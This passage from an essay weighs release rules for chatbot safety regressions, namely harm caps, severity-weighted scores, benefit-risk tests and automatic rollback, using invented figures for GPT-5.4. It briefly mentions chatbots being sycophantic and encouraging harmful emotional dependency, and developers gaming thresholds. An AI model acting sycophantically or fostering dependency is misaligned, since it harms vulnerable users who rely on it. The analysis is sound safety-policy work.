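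To apply a cap to GPT-5.4, suppose the model sends a billion replies a week. Suppose also that serious harm follows one in 20,000 emotional reliance failures, one in 2,000 mental health failures and one in 1,000 self-harm failures. These numbers are invented.

| Serious harms per week | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with 20% more use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 6.3 | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| Mental health | 17.5 | 26.0 | 31.2 |
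| Self-harm | 51.0 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Total | 74.8 | 79.1 | 94.9 |

With a cap of 80, GPT-5.4 passes at launch but exceeds the cap after a small increase in use. The developer would then have to improve the model or restrict its use, although the model hasn't changed. This makes sense if new users previously had no chatbot. But if they are switching from a more dangerous one, turning them away could increase total harm. A cap for each company also favours small companies, since ten services with a tenth of the users each could together cause ten times as much harm as a single large service would be allowed to.

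The weakest input is the chance of harm per failure. A developer that assumes one tenth of the true value can pass while causing ten times the permitted harm, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Aviation hasn't fully solved this problem either. The National Academies found that the FAA's guidance didn't explain how uncertainty in its risk figures should affect decisions.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using limits on risk mainly to set limits on things that companies can measure more reliably. For example, a developer might tolerate 40 serious harms a week from self-harm failures and assume that one failure in 1,000 causes serious harm. It could then allow 40,000 failures a week, or 4 per 100,000 replies if the chatbot gives a billion replies a week. If use doubled, the limit would fall to 2 per 100,000. Outsiders could then check the failure rate, and the assumption about harm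 would at least be public.

The cap counts each serious harm equally, whoever suffers it, so 80 harms among 10,000 teenagers count the same as 80 spread across all users. The cap would therefore need an additional limit on the risk to any one person, like HSE's.

### A severity-weighted score

Most people would consider instructions for suicide worse than a possessive remark. A weighted score combines all the changes into one number, giving worse failures more weight. Leaving mental health aside, GPT-5.4 has 19.5 more emotional reliance failures and 1.4 fewer self-harm failures. These changes cancel out only if a self-harm failure weighs about 14 times as much as an emotional reliance failure (19.5 / 1.4).

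Counting mental health failures at half the weight of self-harm failures raises the required self-harm weight from 14 to about 35. If the two have equal weight, no weight is high enough, because mental health failures rose by more than self-harm failures fell.

The harm probabilities in the last table imply weights of 1 for emotional reliance, 10 for mental health and 20 for self-harm. GPT-5.4's score is then:

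> 19.5 × 1 + 1.7 × 10 − 1.4 × 20 = +8.5

A positive score blocks the release. Without the mental health change, which may be due to chance, the score would be −8.5 and the model would pass. The fall in self-harm failures may also be due to chance, so the score looks more precise than the data justify.

HSE found no generally agreed values for such weights, such as how to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also reports little research on combining different AI risks into one judgement. Clinicians could help with part of the problem. For *AILuminate*, a psychiatric research group at Stanford developed a way to judge answers based on the level of suicidal ideation in the prompt. A developer could give a bad answer more weight if the user seemed closer to acting on suicidal thoughts.

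If the company chooses the weights after seeing the results, it can justify almost any release. When mental health is left out, GPT-5.4 is blocked at a self-harm weight of 13 but passes at 15. Someone outside the company would therefore have to set the weights before the results are known. Even if failures involving minors got extra weight, a large improvement for adults could still outweigh worse results for minors. A separate limit for each vulnerable group would prevent this.

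### A benefit–risk test

A rule based only on failures can block a model that helps far more people than it harms. A benefit–risk test could instead require at least 100 additional recoveries from depression for each additional serious harm. In the harm cap example, GPT-5.4 causes about four more serious harms a week than GPT-5.2, so it would need about 425 more recoveries a week to pass. Nobody has measured how many people recover with either model, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

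In 2018, Google promised to proceed with risky AI applications only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague threshold. They describe a more precise version from shipping, where regulators set the amount of benefit needed to justify the risk of one death. The regulators took this ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, which has good accident statistics, and estimated benefits from company revenue.

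Revenue would be a bad measure for chatbots, because a user who has become dependent may pay for longer. Satisfaction ratings have a similar problem, as the April 2025 update showed. The developer would need to measure recovery or daily functioning in a randomised comparison of the two versions, and it should have to choose the outcome measure before seeing the results.

This test may be the most dangerous for small groups, because benefits to other users could outweigh serious harm to them. An upper limit on the risk to any one person, like HSE's, would be a useful safeguard.

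### Release with an automatic rollback

Some failures can be measured only in real use. A developer can therefore release a model and commit to restoring the old version if failures reach a fixed count. Netflix already uses automatic stops for ordinary software, and Williams and colleagues have shown that OpenAI can measure failure rates again after a launch.

Suppose OpenAI had graded 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies in the first week and planned to restore GPT-5.2 if at least 24 encouraged harmful dependency. If GPT-5.4 produced such replies at GPT-5.2's rate, the sample would contain about 13, and the chance of a false alarm would be 0.3%. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, the sample would contain about 32, and the chance of a rollback would be 94%.

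Week-to-week fluctuations would make false alarms more common in practice, unless the developer kept a random group of users on the old version for comparison.

The rule works much less well for rarer failures. The same sample would contain about five mental health failures instead of three or four, too small a difference to act on. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 2.4 million replies from each version. For minors or people with psychosis, the developer might have to wait months for enough data, while the new version kept failing some of them. The developer could keep known minors on the old version until the new one had passed with adults, but this wouldn't reveal failures that affect only minors.

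A developer could avoid a rollback by grading too few replies or by calling a large change a minor update. The rule should specify the sample size, the deadline and the kinds of changes it covers. It should also name the version to restore, since OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 returned users to a version that was still too sycophantic.

### The case against any number

Blocking a release does the least damage before launch, but that is also when the developer knows least about the model's failure rate. The forecasts OpenAI had when it launched GPT-5.4 predicted fewer failures in all three categories. The no-worse rule, the weighted score and the ceilings of 20, 5 and 5 would all have allowed the release. OpenAI could then have cited the result as evidence that the model was safe.

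Another objection is that a bad estimate of harm is worse than none. A threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues point out that this is easy when estimates are uncertain and subjective. Managers might also pay less attention to problems that nobody has measured, such as sycophancy in April 2025.

This is a convincing argument against using a number to approve a release, but a much weaker one against using a number to block it. A one-way rule would block any model that exceeds the limit without automatically approving models below it. Testers could still object, and the developer would still have to add reasonable safeguards. HSE takes a similar approach. It treats its limits as guidelines, acknowledges that they "rarely bite", and expects companies to follow good practice whatever their risk estimates.

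A company that sets no numerical limit still decides how much harm to accept when it releases a model. OpenAI made that decision when it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the regression on self-harm. Without a limit set in advance, a company can look at the result and then find reasons to accept it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, while risk estimates remain unreliable, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold could require further tests or a report to the board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the release. For chatbots, a rule like this would allow for mistakes by the grader and for models whose benefits justify an exception. But if the managers responsible for the launch can grant the exception themselves, they may do so every time, so the decision should belong to someone who doesn't gain from the release.
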